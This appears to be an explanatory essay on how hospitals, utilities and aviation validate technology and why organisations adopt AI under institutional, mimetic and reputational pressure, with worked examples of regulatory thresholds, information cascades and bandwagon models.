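# Why hospitals, utilities and aviation adopt AI under pressure from peers, boards and governments

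## What hospitals, utilities and aviation require before they use new technology

Hospitals, electric utilities and airlines run equipment whose failure can kill people or cut off an essential service to a region. They usually adopt new technology slowly. Suppliers and regulators test it at length, and the people who run it watch it closely afterwards. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that recognises patterns, predicts events or writes text, has entered at least one of these industries much faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of US hospitals reported using AI in 2025. Generative AI, the newest kind, spread faster than electronic health records (EHRs), the software hospitals use to keep patient records, even though large federal incentives supported EHRs.

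That 81% includes hospitals whose AI estimates which patients are about to deteriorate and hospitals whose AI only drafts replies to patients' messages. A hospital can also report using a tool without having validated it. Validation means showing, before and during use, that a system does its intended job safely where people will use it.

### Why these industries are cautious

A hospital usually risks more by adopting a bad device than by adopting a good one a year late, because the delay loses a year of benefit while the bad device may injure patients who had no say in the choice. Utilities and airlines face the same imbalance, often with more lives at stake in a single failure.

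Licensing and liability add to the caution. An airline flies, a nuclear plant runs and a doctor practises only with official permission, which each of them can lose. After an injury, a court asks whether the organisation took reasonable care, and customary practice in the field is strong evidence of what counts as reasonable. An organisation that departs from custom on its own has little to point to when something goes wrong. (Once most of its peers have the new technology, the same reasoning starts to work in the technology's favour.)

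Evidence also comes in slowly because the worst failures are rare. If a device runs for n hours without failing, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. The target for the worst faults in airliners is roughly one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by flying alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or a thousand years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Regulators therefore approve aircraft based on analysis, design rules and partial tests.

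### The ordinary routes to approval

A new drug goes through clinical trials, first small ones that test safety and dose, then larger ones that compare patients who receive it with patients who do not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, sorts medical devices by risk. The riskiest generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Moderate-risk devices usually go through a less demanding process called 510(k). The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, often without a trial in patients. Clearance lets the maker sell the device. Hospitals then apply their own checks through committees for purchasing, medication safety and clinical governance.

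Aviation uses numerical targets. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large airliners, limits the probability of a failure according to the harm it would do. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and about 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one, which involves multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft.

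The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour from an overall aim of less than one accident in 10 million hours across all systems. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one's share is 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Besides meeting the numerical limit, engineers must assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Backup systems make the limit achievable. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a hidden fault has already disabled the backup, the main system can fail about once in a million hours and still meet the limit, since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹.

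Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. It fails when an input triggers a design error, and the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. The agency therefore looks for development assurance, which is evidence of a disciplined process that is more rigorous where a failure would be more severe. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts the usual standard, DO-178C, as one way to comply. At the strictest level, developers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. For the rule "sound the alarm if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up", they can show this with one test in which both conditions are true and two more in which only one of them is true.

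Almost none of these requirements apply to a seat-back entertainment screen. Its maker has to show only that the screen cannot interfere with safety-critical systems. The amount of scrutiny therefore depends on an early judgement about what the equipment is for and what happens if it fails.

Most of what electric utilities buy does not need certification the way an aircraft does. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, a federal commission approves them, and a violation can cost more than a million dollars a day. The standards cover how operators plan and run the grid and how they control changes to critical computers. A utility can recover an investment through customers' bills only if its state commission accepts the spending as prudent, so shareholders may pay for a failed experiment.

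Nuclear plants have the tightest change control. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator compares a proposed change with the safety analysis behind the plant's licence. The operator may make the change without a licence amendment if it stays within set criteria. The operator must first obtain an amendment if the change would raise the frequency of an accident more than minimally, or make possible a type of accident that the analysis didn't consider.

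### The six validation steps

These routes have different vocabularies and much the same parts. Six steps recur.

| Step | Hospitals | Aviation | Electric utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and hazard analysis | Statement of use, patients and hazards in the device submission | Ranking of failure conditions by severity | Comparison of a change with the plant's safety analysis |
| 2. Independent testing | Trials, or maker's tests that the FDA reviews | Tests and analyses that the FAA or its delegates review | Equipment qualification; factory tests that the buyer witnesses |
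| 3. Local testing | Checks against the hospital's own drugs, patients and routines | Proof that equipment works as installed in the aircraft | Commissioning tests on site |
| 4. Staged introduction | One ward or one group of drugs first | Flight tests before passenger service | One plant or substation first |
| 5. Monitoring and incident reporting | Reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions | Reports of service difficulties; mandatory corrective orders | Reports of grid disturbances and nuclear events |
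| 6. Renewed approval after changes | New 510(k) for a significant change | Analysis of the change, then fresh verification | Licence amendment for a nuclear change outside the criteria |

The second step is often only partly independent. The maker usually runs and pays for the tests, and a regulator, a customer or a separate team examines the results. Regulators have most influence over the first two steps and the last, while the adopting organisation does most of the local testing and decides how quickly to expand. If a product never goes before a regulator, nobody will carry out these steps unless the adopter does.

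### An infusion pump through all six steps

An infusion pump pushes medicine into a patient at a controlled rate. A "smart" pump also stores a list of medicines with dose limits, called a drug library, and warns the nurse when someone programs a dose outside those limits. Smart pumps work without AI, and their history is well documented.

First, the manufacturer describes how the infusion pump will be used. In guidance issued in 2014, the FDA asks it to state where the pump will be used, on which patients, and by which route the drug enters the body. The manufacturer then works through possible hazards, including mechanical faults such as a blocked tube and human errors such as a nurse ignoring warnings because they appear too often. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer present all this as a safety assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

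The maker of an infusion pump tests the complete system, including its tubing and network, and studies whether representative users can operate it. If simulated use cannot answer the safety questions, the FDA recommends a clinical investigation. Before clearing the pump, the agency reviews the results and may inspect the factory.

Hospitals then do their own testing. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* (Shah and Jani, 2020) describes how a London teaching hospital did this. Nurses and a medication safety pharmacist helped the medical physics team choose a pump. Staff held a hazard workshop and wrote a clinical safety case. Pharmacists then spent about 18 months building the drug library, far longer than planned, because different departments gave the same drug at different concentrations. A limit that suited one ward could have been wrong for the next, so the pump's maker could not have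 done this work off site.

Practice varies more at the fourth step. Most of the 13 published accounts that Shah and Jani reviewed covered particular units, such as intensive care, or particular drugs, but the London hospital set out to equip every clinical area. A smaller introduction lets staff get close attention. In *Making drug delivery in the ICU safer*, Dimech, Le Page and colleagues (2012) reported individual training for 85 intensive care nurses at the Royal Marsden, another London hospital. They also reported that staff across Britain used the pumps' safety software only 50% of the time on average, so approving a safeguard does not ensure that staff use it.

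Once infusion pumps are in use, manufacturers must tell the FDA when one may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it recurred. The FDA learned of many problems through these reports. From 2003 it saw a sharp rise in the most serious class of recall for the pumps, and it traced many of the problems to design faults that better validation could have caught before sale.

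The Alaris pump, made by Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD), went through the sixth step. MedTech Dive reported that in 2020, after a string of recalls, the FDA required BD to file a new 510(k) so that the agency could review changes to the device. BD applied in April 2021, according to Medical Design Sourcing's *BD Alaris Infusion System updated FDA clearance*. BD (2023) announced the clearance, which covered both hardware and software, on July 21, 2023, 27 months after applying. In a letter to customers, BD (2023) wrote that the FDA expected every Alaris device in the US market to be brought up to the cleared version, which the company thought would take years.

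### Why machine learning fits these routes badly

A pump's software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, which underlies most current AI, the programmer chooses the form of a model and a procedure for training it. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and doing so is often impossible.

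Predictive AI estimates the chance of an outcome, such as equipment failure or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. The most common generative use in US hospitals is ambient documentation, software that listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. A prediction is easier to check, because it can be compared with whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. A draft note has no single correct wording, and a fluent one can leave out an allergy or describe an examination that never took place, so someone has to check it against the visit.

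Both kinds strain the existing methods. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* identified several mismatches with the agency's software standards, which call for repeatable results, complete traceability of requirements and thorough tests across typical inputs. The standards also have no provisions for training data. Repeatability is only partly a problem, because once training stops, a model can give the same output for the same input, unless its designers add randomness, as they commonly do in text generators. The other difficulties remain. A neural network, a common type of learned model, consists largely of multiplications and additions, with few written decisions like the landing-gear alarm, so a handful of tests can run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about how it will handle an unfamiliar input. In 2024, the FAA wrote on its *Technical Discipline* page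 for machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance."

A model's performance also changes from place to place. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Where only 2% have it, the same model produces 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The 80% may change too, because a model may have learned that doctors order a certain blood test when they suspect sepsis, which is no help in a hospital that orders the test for everyone. The remedy is local evaluation, in which the adopting organisation tests the model on its own data. National approval cannot replace this.

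Updates to AI models cause problems at the sixth step. When a developer modifies conventional aircraft software, the FAA calls for a change impact analysis to identify what the change affects and what must be verified again. Retraining can change every weight in a model at once, leaving no unchanged part to exempt from testing. A supplier can also replace a model that runs on remote servers several times a year, while the Alaris review alone took more than two years.

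Much depends on whether the system is advisory, meaning that a person reads its recommendation and decides, or automatic, meaning that it acts by itself. Hospital leaders say they prefer advisory systems, according to a survey released by a vendor, Carta Healthcare, and covered in Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI*. Human review can stop an error, but the FAA does not assume that it will. If an aircraft's safety depends on the crew's response, the agency expects the manufacturer to verify that the crew will notice the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. A sepsis model also depends on staff responding to its warnings. In the hospital where 2% of patients have sepsis, six of every seven alarms are false, and nurses have to keep answering them.

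## Why organisations in the same field grow alike

Two hospitals a thousand miles apart can have different owners, patients and finances and still have nearly the same departments, job titles and committees. They also tend to buy the same new technology within a few years of each other. The usual explanation is that organisations adopt what works, and fall behind if they don't. From the late 1970s, several American sociologists argued that organisations also adopt things because outsiders expect a proper hospital or utility to have them. An organisation that outsiders regard as a proper and competent one of its kind has what sociologists call legitimacy. Legitimacy helps it attract customers, loans and political support, whether or not the new arrangement works.

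A hospital that buys a sepsis model to look up to date has less reason to measure its effect on sepsis deaths than one that buys it to reduce them. Announcing the purchase already makes the hospital look up to date, so it has little to gain from a careful test, which could show that the model doesn't work.

### The field and its three pressures

DiMaggio and Powell (2000) made the best-known version of the argument in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983. They held that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main forces that make organisations bureaucratic. Paradoxically, they argued, managers who each make a sensible attempt to change their own organisation end up making all the organisations more alike. They called this process institutional isomorphism, from the Greek for "same shape".

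DiMaggio and Powell's argument starts with the organisational field, a set of organisations that together make up a recognisable area of activity. The field of US hospitals includes the hospitals, the insurers that pay them, the companies that sell them drugs and software, the medical schools, the accrediting bodies and the regulators. A field forms over time as its members deal with one another more often, exchange more information, sort themselves into leaders and followers, and come to think of themselves as being in the same business. A hospital then has particular organisations to resemble, and comes under coercive, mimetic and normative pressure to do so. DiMaggio and Powell attached conditions to each type of pressure, which Leeman, Wangen and colleagues (2022) restated for health care in *Applying Theory to Explain the Influence of Factors External to an Organization*.

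Coercive pressure comes from law, government or anyone else an organisation depends on. It should be stronger where organisations deal with state agencies, rely on public money or get a vital resource from a single source. If a public insurer began paying hospitals extra for running a sepsis model, hospitals would buy one, including those whose nurses already caught sepsis early.

Mimetic pressure is pressure to copy organisations that seem successful when the best choice is uncertain. It should rise when evidence about what works is scarce, people understand the technology poorly and goals are ambiguous. Ambient documentation software, which drafts clinical notes, can meet all three conditions. A hospital executive cannot easily establish whether the drafts are as accurate as notes that doctors type, or settle whether the purpose is better records or shorter working days. The executive can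 easily find out that a famous medical centre has bought the software. Copying that centre takes little effort and has some justification, since the centre may have learned something.

Normative pressure comes from professional training, associations and shared standards, and it should be greatest in highly professionalised fields such as health care. If a society of radiologists added AI image-reading to its training curriculum, newly qualified radiologists would expect hospitals to have it. A hospital without it might struggle to recruit them, even though no regulator had required it and no executive had copied a rival.

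There is less direct evidence on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, Endacott and Leonardi cite Iwuanyanwu's (2021) finding that organisations are more likely to invest in AI when they feel pressure to satisfy customers and become more competitive in their field. This is consistent with the theory, but equally consistent with ordinary commercial competition.

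People can also create these pressures deliberately. Leeman and colleagues describe how a network of community clinics could spread a five-step routine for helping smokers quit. The clinics' leaders would get insurers and accreditors to require the routine, form a group where clinics learn what their peers are doing, and publicise endorsements from professional societies. Good evidence supports this routine, but the method doesn't depend on such evidence, and a software vendor could use it too.

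In this theory, organisations converge on whatever their field treats as proper, which may be caution rather than new technology. Aircraft makers face more coercive pressure than most companies, and one effect is that they all develop flight software in much the same laborious way. Generative AI spread through hospitals faster than electronic health records did, even though the records had federal incentives behind them, so government coercion does not explain every case of rapid adoption. If institutional pressure explains the speed of generative AI's spread, much of that pressure must have come from peers, the professions or some other party that hospitals depend on.

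### When adoption and daily work come apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked what happens inside an organisation that adopts practices for the sake of legitimacy. They began with rationalised myths, which are widely shared beliefs that a certain department, profession or technique is the rational means to some end. Such a belief may be true, but it is a myth because organisations take it for granted without evaluating its effect on their work.

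Technologies can be myths too. Meyer and Rowan wrote that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". Following custom does the same for an organisation in court. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is economic forecasts, which reassure investors and customers "though no one may read, understand, or believe them". After a failure, managers can also use the forecasts to show that they followed a prudent procedure. A hospital could use an AI risk score in the same way after a patient's death, whatever its doctors had thought of the score.

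The difficulty is that a general rule often fits local work badly. A conventional treatment may make little sense for a particular patient, and a government curriculum may not suit the pupils in the room. An organisation that enforced its formal rules strictly would keep producing records of the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argued that it decouples instead. It keeps the formal structure, leaves people to do the work as they see fit, and avoids looking too closely at the results. Hospitals, they wrote, treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. (US hospitals now have to report a good deal about outcomes, so the example has aged.)

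Managers assume, without inspecting the work, that professionals are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders assume the same of the organisation. Meyer and Rowan called this the logic of confidence. They did not consider it a fraud, because people who feel trusted often work hard to make things work. But they also proposed that such organisations try to minimise evaluation by both managers and outsiders. Boards, accreditors and government agencies go along with this because accepting a credential at face value is more predictable than inspecting the work.

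They did not expect this everywhere. Their scale starts with organisations whose output is easy to judge, such as car makers, whose customers can inspect each car. It ends with schools, because nobody can inspect a graduate in that way. They mentioned American utilities as firms whose regulated rates secured their profits regardless of costs, which sheltered them from one of the usual penalties for inefficiency. Some outputs can also be easier to judge than others within a single organisation or industry. When a generator trips offline, the failure is obvious within seconds, while a clinical note that omits an allergy may cause no visible trouble for years. By this reasoning, decoupling should be more common in clinical record-keeping than in running generators.

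With AI, decoupling can take two forms that carry different risks. A hospital may announce a tool that staff seldom use, and so lose the benefit it paid for. This would be a more extreme case of what happened with the safety software on British infusion pumps. Or staff may use the tool every day without effective oversight. A committee meets and a policy calls for monitoring, but nobody compares the model's alarms with what happened to the patients. This is worse because the model's errors reach patients, while someone reading the hospital's policies would think it had adopted the tool carefully.

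### Early adopters and late adopters

Tolbert and Zucker (1983) tested an idea related to Meyer and Rowan's theory on American cities, which between 1880 and 1935 gradually replaced political patronage with civil service rules for hiring and promoting officials. Before about 1915, a city's own characteristics helped to predict whether it would adopt the rules, which suggested that cities adopted them to deal with particular administrative problems. Later, those characteristics stopped predicting adoption, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that a proper city was by then expected to have the rules. Where a state required them, cities adopted them quickly, without the gradual change of motive.

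Tolbert and Zucker's conclusion, that early adopters seek results and later ones seek legitimacy, is known as the two-stage model. They inferred the second part from finding that cities' needs no longer predicted which of them adopted, not from observing cities seek approval. That finding could have other causes. Once the cities with the worst problems have adopted, those that remain are more alike, so their characteristics predict adoption less well. Writing a set of rules also becomes easier when other cities have published theirs.

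A better test would record what adopters did and what results they got. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) ran such a test on total quality management (TQM) in *Customization Or Conformity*, using survey and archival data from over 2,700 US hospitals. TQM is a management programme for reducing errors and improving performance, in which staff typically study a process, measure its faults and change it.

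Westphal, Gulati and Shortell looked at when each hospital adopted total quality management, which other hospitals it had alliances with and whether it belonged to a hospital system. They also measured conformity, meaning how closely a hospital's programme matched the normal pattern among other adopters. If most programmes contained the same ten practices, for example, a hospital that adopted all ten would have conformed. A hospital whose main problem was late laboratory results might have customised its programme by adopting three of the ten and adding two of its own.

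According to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki for academic papers, *Customization or conformity?* hypothesises that late adopters of total quality management (TQM) would conform more than early ones, and that greater conformity would go with more legitimacy and less efficiency. It also hypothesises that having more partners with TQM would mean more conformity among late adopters but less among early ones. A plausible reason is that a hospital in touch with other pioneers hears about their experiments and learns how to adapt the programme, while one that asks around ten years later hears about the standard package.

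The results supported this account. Early adopters customised TQM to gain efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting its usual form. A late adopter could therefore win outsiders' approval with a programme that did less for its operations. A count of hospitals with TQM would not have shown this difference, because it would have grouped early and late adopters together.

The study leaves some doubt about causes. Hospitals that adopt early may have better managers, who would have got more out of any programme. If so, conformity would be as much a symptom of weak management as a source of inefficiency.

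Kennedy and Fiss (2009) returned to TQM in US hospitals and objected to dividing the motives, arguing that wanting to perform well and wanting to look good go together among early and late adopters alike. In their account, managers who adopt early see a chance to gain money and standing, while those who adopt later fear losing both if they hold out. This seems more realistic than a model in which hospitals lose interest in results after a certain date, because a hospital that becomes safer usually improves its reputation as well. But although a hospital that fears falling behind still wants results, it also wants to decide quickly, which leaves less time for testing.

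Even a hospital that cares only about results may be working from poor information. AcaWiki's *The rhetoric and reality of Total Quality Management* describes a 1998 study in which Mark Zbaracki used in-depth interviews to compare what people in several organisations claimed about TQM with what they did. He described a cycle in which managers took up optimistic claims, had mixed experiences and then passed on mainly the successes, so later adopters did not hear about many of the failures.

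### Other reasons for looking alike

The main weakness of institutional theory is that the similarity it explains can have other causes. Organisations may have similar needs. Doctors nearly everywhere spend hours on notes, so a tool that shortened the work would appeal to most hospitals even if none of them knew what the others were doing.

A falling price can produce the same pattern. Suppose the yearly benefit of a tool follows a bell curve across hospitals, with an average of $500,000 and a standard deviation of $150,000, and each hospital subscribes as soon as the yearly price drops below its own benefit. At $800,000, about 2% of hospitals subscribe. If the price falls by $100,000 each year, the share rises to 9%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 91% and 98%. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. People often read this as a sign of imitation, but in this example each hospital decides independently.

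Hospitals may also share a supplier. The three pressures all act on an organisation from outside, but Endacott and Leonardi argue that an AI tool that learns from the pooled data of many customers can also make organisations alike from within. They reason that the tool selects what works for the average user, so each organisation that lets it decide moves towards that average. In their example of predictive text, someone types "I hope" and the software offers "this finds you well", although the writer may have had something more particular in mind. If enough people accept the suggestion, everyone's letters become more alike. The argument is conceptual, and Endacott and Leonardi illustrate it with scheduling software but don't measure how far organisations converge.

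If they are right, the two-stage model may suit AI less well than it suited TQM. The early hospitals gained by customising TQM, a set of management practices that they could separate and adapt. A hospital that buys a finished AI model can usually choose where to use it and perhaps set an alarm threshold, but it often cannot rebuild the model. If it cannot, even the first buyer gets something close to the standard form.

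Suppliers can be a source of institutional pressure as well as an alternative explanation for why organisations grow alike. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful companies try to build their goals into public opinion and law, as car makers did with the standards for a satisfactory car. Organisations may also copy one another without caring about legitimacy. In an information cascade, for example, each adopter follows earlier ones and ignores its own evidence.

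Data on adoption dates alone cannot tell these explanations apart. They do, however, make different predictions about who adopts, when, and what happens next.

| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar needs | Organisations with the largest problem adopt first | Need does not predict adoption |
| Falling price | Adoption jumps after price cuts | Adoption spreads while the price holds steady |
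| Shared supplier | One supplier's customers adopt together, soon after a release | Neighbours with different suppliers adopt together |
| Copying peers | An organisation becomes more likely to adopt after learning that its peers have, at the same price and level of need | News of peers' adoption makes no difference |
| Search for legitimacy | Adopters gain approval even when results do not improve | Approval depends on results, and adopters without results drop the tool |

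Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they are hard to separate because peers usually have similar needs, pay similar prices and buy from the same companies. If two neighbouring hospitals adopt a tool in the same year, any row of the table might explain it. The most convincing evidence comes from cases where one factor changes for some organisations but not others. For example, a supplier might release a tool to half its customers a year before the rest, or some managers might learn by chance what their rivals have done.

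### What late adopters copy

The theory predicts that a late adopter will copy what it can see. It can see which product a leading hospital bought, that the hospital has an AI committee, and perhaps the text of its policy. It is much less likely to see the months that analysts spent comparing the model with that hospital's own patient records, or the routine checks that followed. Local testing and monitoring are therefore the validation steps most easily lost in copying, and if a late adopter omits them, there may be nobody else to do them.

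Late adopters have a plausible excuse for not testing a product themselves, since others have already tested it. This excuse is somewhat convincing for the mechanical parts of an infusion pump, but much less so for a predictive model, whose share of false alarms can differ greatly between hospitals. It also gets weaker as more hospitals rely on it. If each assumes that earlier adopters did the testing, fifty adoptions may rest on a single local evaluation, or on none.

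The prediction changes if organisations in the field treat testing as part of the proper form. A company that enters the market for airliners copies the certification work along with the design, because it cannot sell the aircraft otherwise. An accrediting body could similarly push hospitals to test by asking for the results of a local evaluation. Meyer and Rowan's argument suggests that some hospitals would respond with a ceremonial test, done only to have a report on file. The accreditor could make that harder by asking for details such as how many alarms the model raised last month, how many were correct and what the hospital changed as a result.

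Researchers could check the prediction by comparing how often early and late adopters of the same product ran a local evaluation. They would need to compare hospitals with similar staff and budgets, since a late adopter may be a small hospital that skips the evaluation because it has no analysts to do it. If the gap between early and late adopters disappears in that comparison, institutional theory is not needed to explain it, and late adopters mainly need money or outside help with testing. If the gap remains, extra money alone may not lead them to test.

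## How firms respond when they learn that peers are adopting

Economists have built models of why organisations copy their peers. More recently, they have run experiments in which they tell a randomly chosen half of the firms how many of their competitors use AI.

A firm may adopt a tool after its peers do because they seem to know something about it, or because they could use it to pull ahead. A manager may also follow other buyers because a failed purchase attracts less blame when many others made the same one. A hospital that adopts a tool because its peers seem better informed has more reason to welcome an independent evaluation than one that fears falling behind.

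### How a whole field can settle on the wrong choice

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, modeled people who decide one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose but not why. Suppose hospitals decide in turn whether to buy a sepsis tool that initially has a 50% chance of working. Each has some private evidence, such as a small trial or its doctors' opinion, which is right 70% of the time. A hospital buys if its own evidence and the earlier choices together suggest that the tool probably works, and flips a coin if they are evenly balanced.

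The first hospital follows its own evidence. If it buys, the second hospital can infer that this evidence was favourable. The second hospital also buys if its own evidence is favourable. If its own evidence is unfavourable, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the hospital flips a coin.

The third hospital sees that the first two have bought the tool. The chance of two purchases is 59.5% if the tool works (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½) and 19.5% if it doesn't (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½). Two purchases therefore make it 75% likely that the tool works (0.595 ÷ 0.790). If the third hospital's own evidence is unfavourable, the likelihood drops to 57%, which is still better than even, so the hospital buys the tool anyway.

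If the first two hospitals buy the tool, the third will buy it whatever its own evidence. The fourth knows this, so it learns nothing from the third's purchase. It and every later hospital are therefore in the same position as the third and also buy, a pattern called an information cascade. Two early refusals start a run of refusals in the same way. If the first two hospitals make different choices, their evidence cancels out and the third decides on its own evidence, as the first did.

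If the tool works, the first two hospitals start a run of purchases 59.5% of the time and a run of refusals 19.5% of the time. The remaining 21% of the time they disagree, and the next two hospitals face the same odds. The field therefore ends up wrongly refusing the tool 24.7% of the time (0.195 ÷ (0.195 + 0.595)). One of the two runs usually starts quickly, since the chance that neither has started after six hospitals is 0.21³, which is less than 1%.

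A hospital that relied only on its own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps a little. Sharing evidence would help far more. The last column below shows how often 11 hospitals would be wrong if they compared their evidence and followed the majority.

| How often each hospital's evidence is right | One hospital alone is wrong | A field that copies is wrong | 11 hospitals that share evidence are wrong |
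|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

A large number of adopters may therefore be weak evidence that a tool works. In a cascade, where later buyers copy earlier ones, the chance that the tool works is 75% after two purchases and still 75%, or 3 to 1, after 200 in a row. If ten hospitals had each reported favourable evidence of their own, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1. A buyer who looks at a vendor's list of 200 customers can't tell whether those customers relied on their own evidence or copied earlier buyers.

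A well-informed early adopter can make the whole field more likely to choose wrongly. Suppose the first hospital's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If the second hospital's evidence disagrees with the first hospital's choice, it follows the first, which is slightly more likely to be right, instead of choosing at random as it would if their evidence were equally reliable. Every later hospital also follows the first, so they all choose wrongly 29% of the time.

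Bikhchandani and colleagues add that if evidence costs money, people will collect it only until a cascade starts. In the example, the third hospital would buy the tool even after an unfavourable result, so it has no reason to pay for a test that is right 70% of the time. Late adopters may therefore skip local evaluation even if they don't care how they look to outsiders.

The argument applies only to weak tests, because a test that is right more than about 75% of the time can still change the decision after two purchases. The example also assumes that the tool is equally good for everyone, but a sepsis model's share of false alarms depends on the hospital's patients. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect cascades to start later, and less often, when the value of adopting varies. They also warn that some people will adopt something that doesn't suit them, because they don't know how their predecessors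 differed from them.

Cascades are easy to break because even a long run of hospitals making the same choice carries no more weight than the private evidence of two hospitals. One published result, even one slightly weaker than a single hospital's private evidence, can make the next hospital consider its own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for evidence that is right 75% of the time. Without any published results, the 1,000th person to decide is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one published result per 1,000 decisions, and to 98% with ten.

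Their main medical example is tonsillectomy. For decades, surgeons routinely removed children's tonsils without controlled studies to support the practice. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times that rate, and differences in medical opinion were the only explanation anyone could find. Separate local cascades would produce this pattern, but so could surgeons having trained under the same teachers.

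### Fear of rivals and fear of blame

Rivalry can make a firm copy others even when it learns nothing from them. Suppose a tool for scheduling operations costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of bringing in $2 million. The expected loss is $400,000, so a hospital with no rivals should decline. Now suppose that its rivals have bought the tool and that, if it works, they will take $3 million of business from any hospital without it. Staying out has an expected cost of $900,000, and buying has become the cheaper option although the tool is no more likely to work. (An electric utility with a regional monopoly has little reason to make this calculation.)

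The third motive is the manager's own career. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. This can be rational for the manager even though it is wasteful for society.

In *Reputational Herding*, lecture notes on the model, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that able managers each see part of the same truth, while poor ones see unrelated noise. The argument depends on able managers sometimes all being wrong together, which happens because some of what determines an investment's success is unpredictable. Observers can therefore blame a shared mistake on misleading evidence that would have fooled anyone, whereas a manager who makes a mistake alone looks like a poor one.

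An executive can look more able after making the same mistake as a peer than after being right when the peer is wrong. Suppose half of all executives are able and see identical evidence that is right 70% of the time, while the rest guess at random. Two executives each follow their own evidence. If both turn out to be wrong, an observer should put the chance that the second is able at 53%. That chance is 47% if only the second is right, and 20% if only the second is wrong.

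Real cases should be less extreme, because able executives sometimes disagree. The figures also depend on observers thinking that each executive decided independently. If observers suspect copying, they should be less impressed by agreement.

Scharfstein and Stein held that managers have an incentive to imitate only if able managers tend to see the same thing. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers in the same model can herd without this tendency, except in degenerate cases. A plausible reason is that good forecasters are usually right, so a manager who wants to look like one picks the option that earlier choices suggest is more likely to succeed. If so, concern for reputation could lead managers to copy others in more situations than the original argument covered.

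Reputational herding is harder to correct than a cascade. A hospital in a cascade ignores its own evidence because that evidence is too weak to change its decision, so a better test would help. An executive who fears standing out may ignore even a good test unless the result is public. A public result makes it harder for the executive to claim later that anyone would have made the same mistake.

### The bandwagon formula

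Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993), in *Institutional and competitive bandwagons*, modelled two pressures that grow with the number of adopters. Organisations that have not adopted fear looking different from the many that have, and they fear below-average performance if many competitors profit. The two researchers restated the formula in a later paper, Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*:

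B(i,k) = I(i) + A × n(k−1)

I(i) is organisation i's own estimate of the profit from adopting, which may be negative. A is the level of ambiguity about the innovation's value, and n(k−1) is the number of organisations that had adopted by the end of the previous round. The organisation adopts in round k if the total, B(i,k), is above zero. If its estimate is negative, the distance from zero is its threshold, the amount of pressure it can resist.

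Suppose five hospitals estimate their profit from a tool at +0.5, −0.3, −0.7, −1.1 and −3.0, in units of $100,000, and A is 0.4. At first only the hospital with the positive estimate buys. Its purchase adds 0.4 to every other hospital's total, which moves the second hospital from −0.3 to +0.1, so it buys too. Two adopters add 0.8, enough to bring in the third hospital, and three add 1.2, enough to bring in the fourth. Four adopters add only 1.6, so the fifth hospital stays out and the bandwagon stops. The four hospitals that bought the tool had expected to lose an average of $40,000 on it.

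The outcome can depend on a single hospital's estimate. If the second hospital had estimated −0.5 instead of −0.3, no others would have followed the first. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson found a similar sensitivity when they simulated groups of 20 organisations whose average estimate was a loss. If the estimates were close together, almost no organisation expected a profit, so no bandwagon started. A slightly wider spread produced many adoptions, but a very wide one produced fewer, because large gaps between one organisation's estimate and the next stopped the bandwagon.

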